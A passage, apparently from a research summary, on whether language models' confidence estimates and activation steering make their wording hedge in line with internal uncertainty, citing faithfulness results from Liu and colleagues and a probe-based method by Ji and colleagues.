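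Neither method adds text or changes the answer. They make a model more useful only if the system uses the score, such as by displaying it, adding a hedge or withholding the answer. If the system withholds answers, the number of answerable questions it refuses would depend on where the developer sets the cutoff, which this comparison did not test.

Better estimates of confidence don't automatically lead to better wording. When Liu and colleagues only asked models to hedge, measured faithfulness was at least 0.51 in all 16 combinations of model and question set. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.17 when they added a method that estimates confidence from the probabilities of the most relevant tokens. A prompt that made models list facts and reflect on them before answering also lowered it, to between 0.17 and 0.29.

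Steering is meant to connect the internal signal to the text. It adds a chosen direction to the model's activations as it writes, whereas Fein and colleagues' correction for reward models removed one. If the added direction represents doubt, the wording should become more cautious without any instruction in the prompt. Liu and colleagues know of only one earlier method for making a model's wording match its internal uncertainty, by Ji and colleagues (2025). That method requires probes and access to the weights, so customers who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use it.
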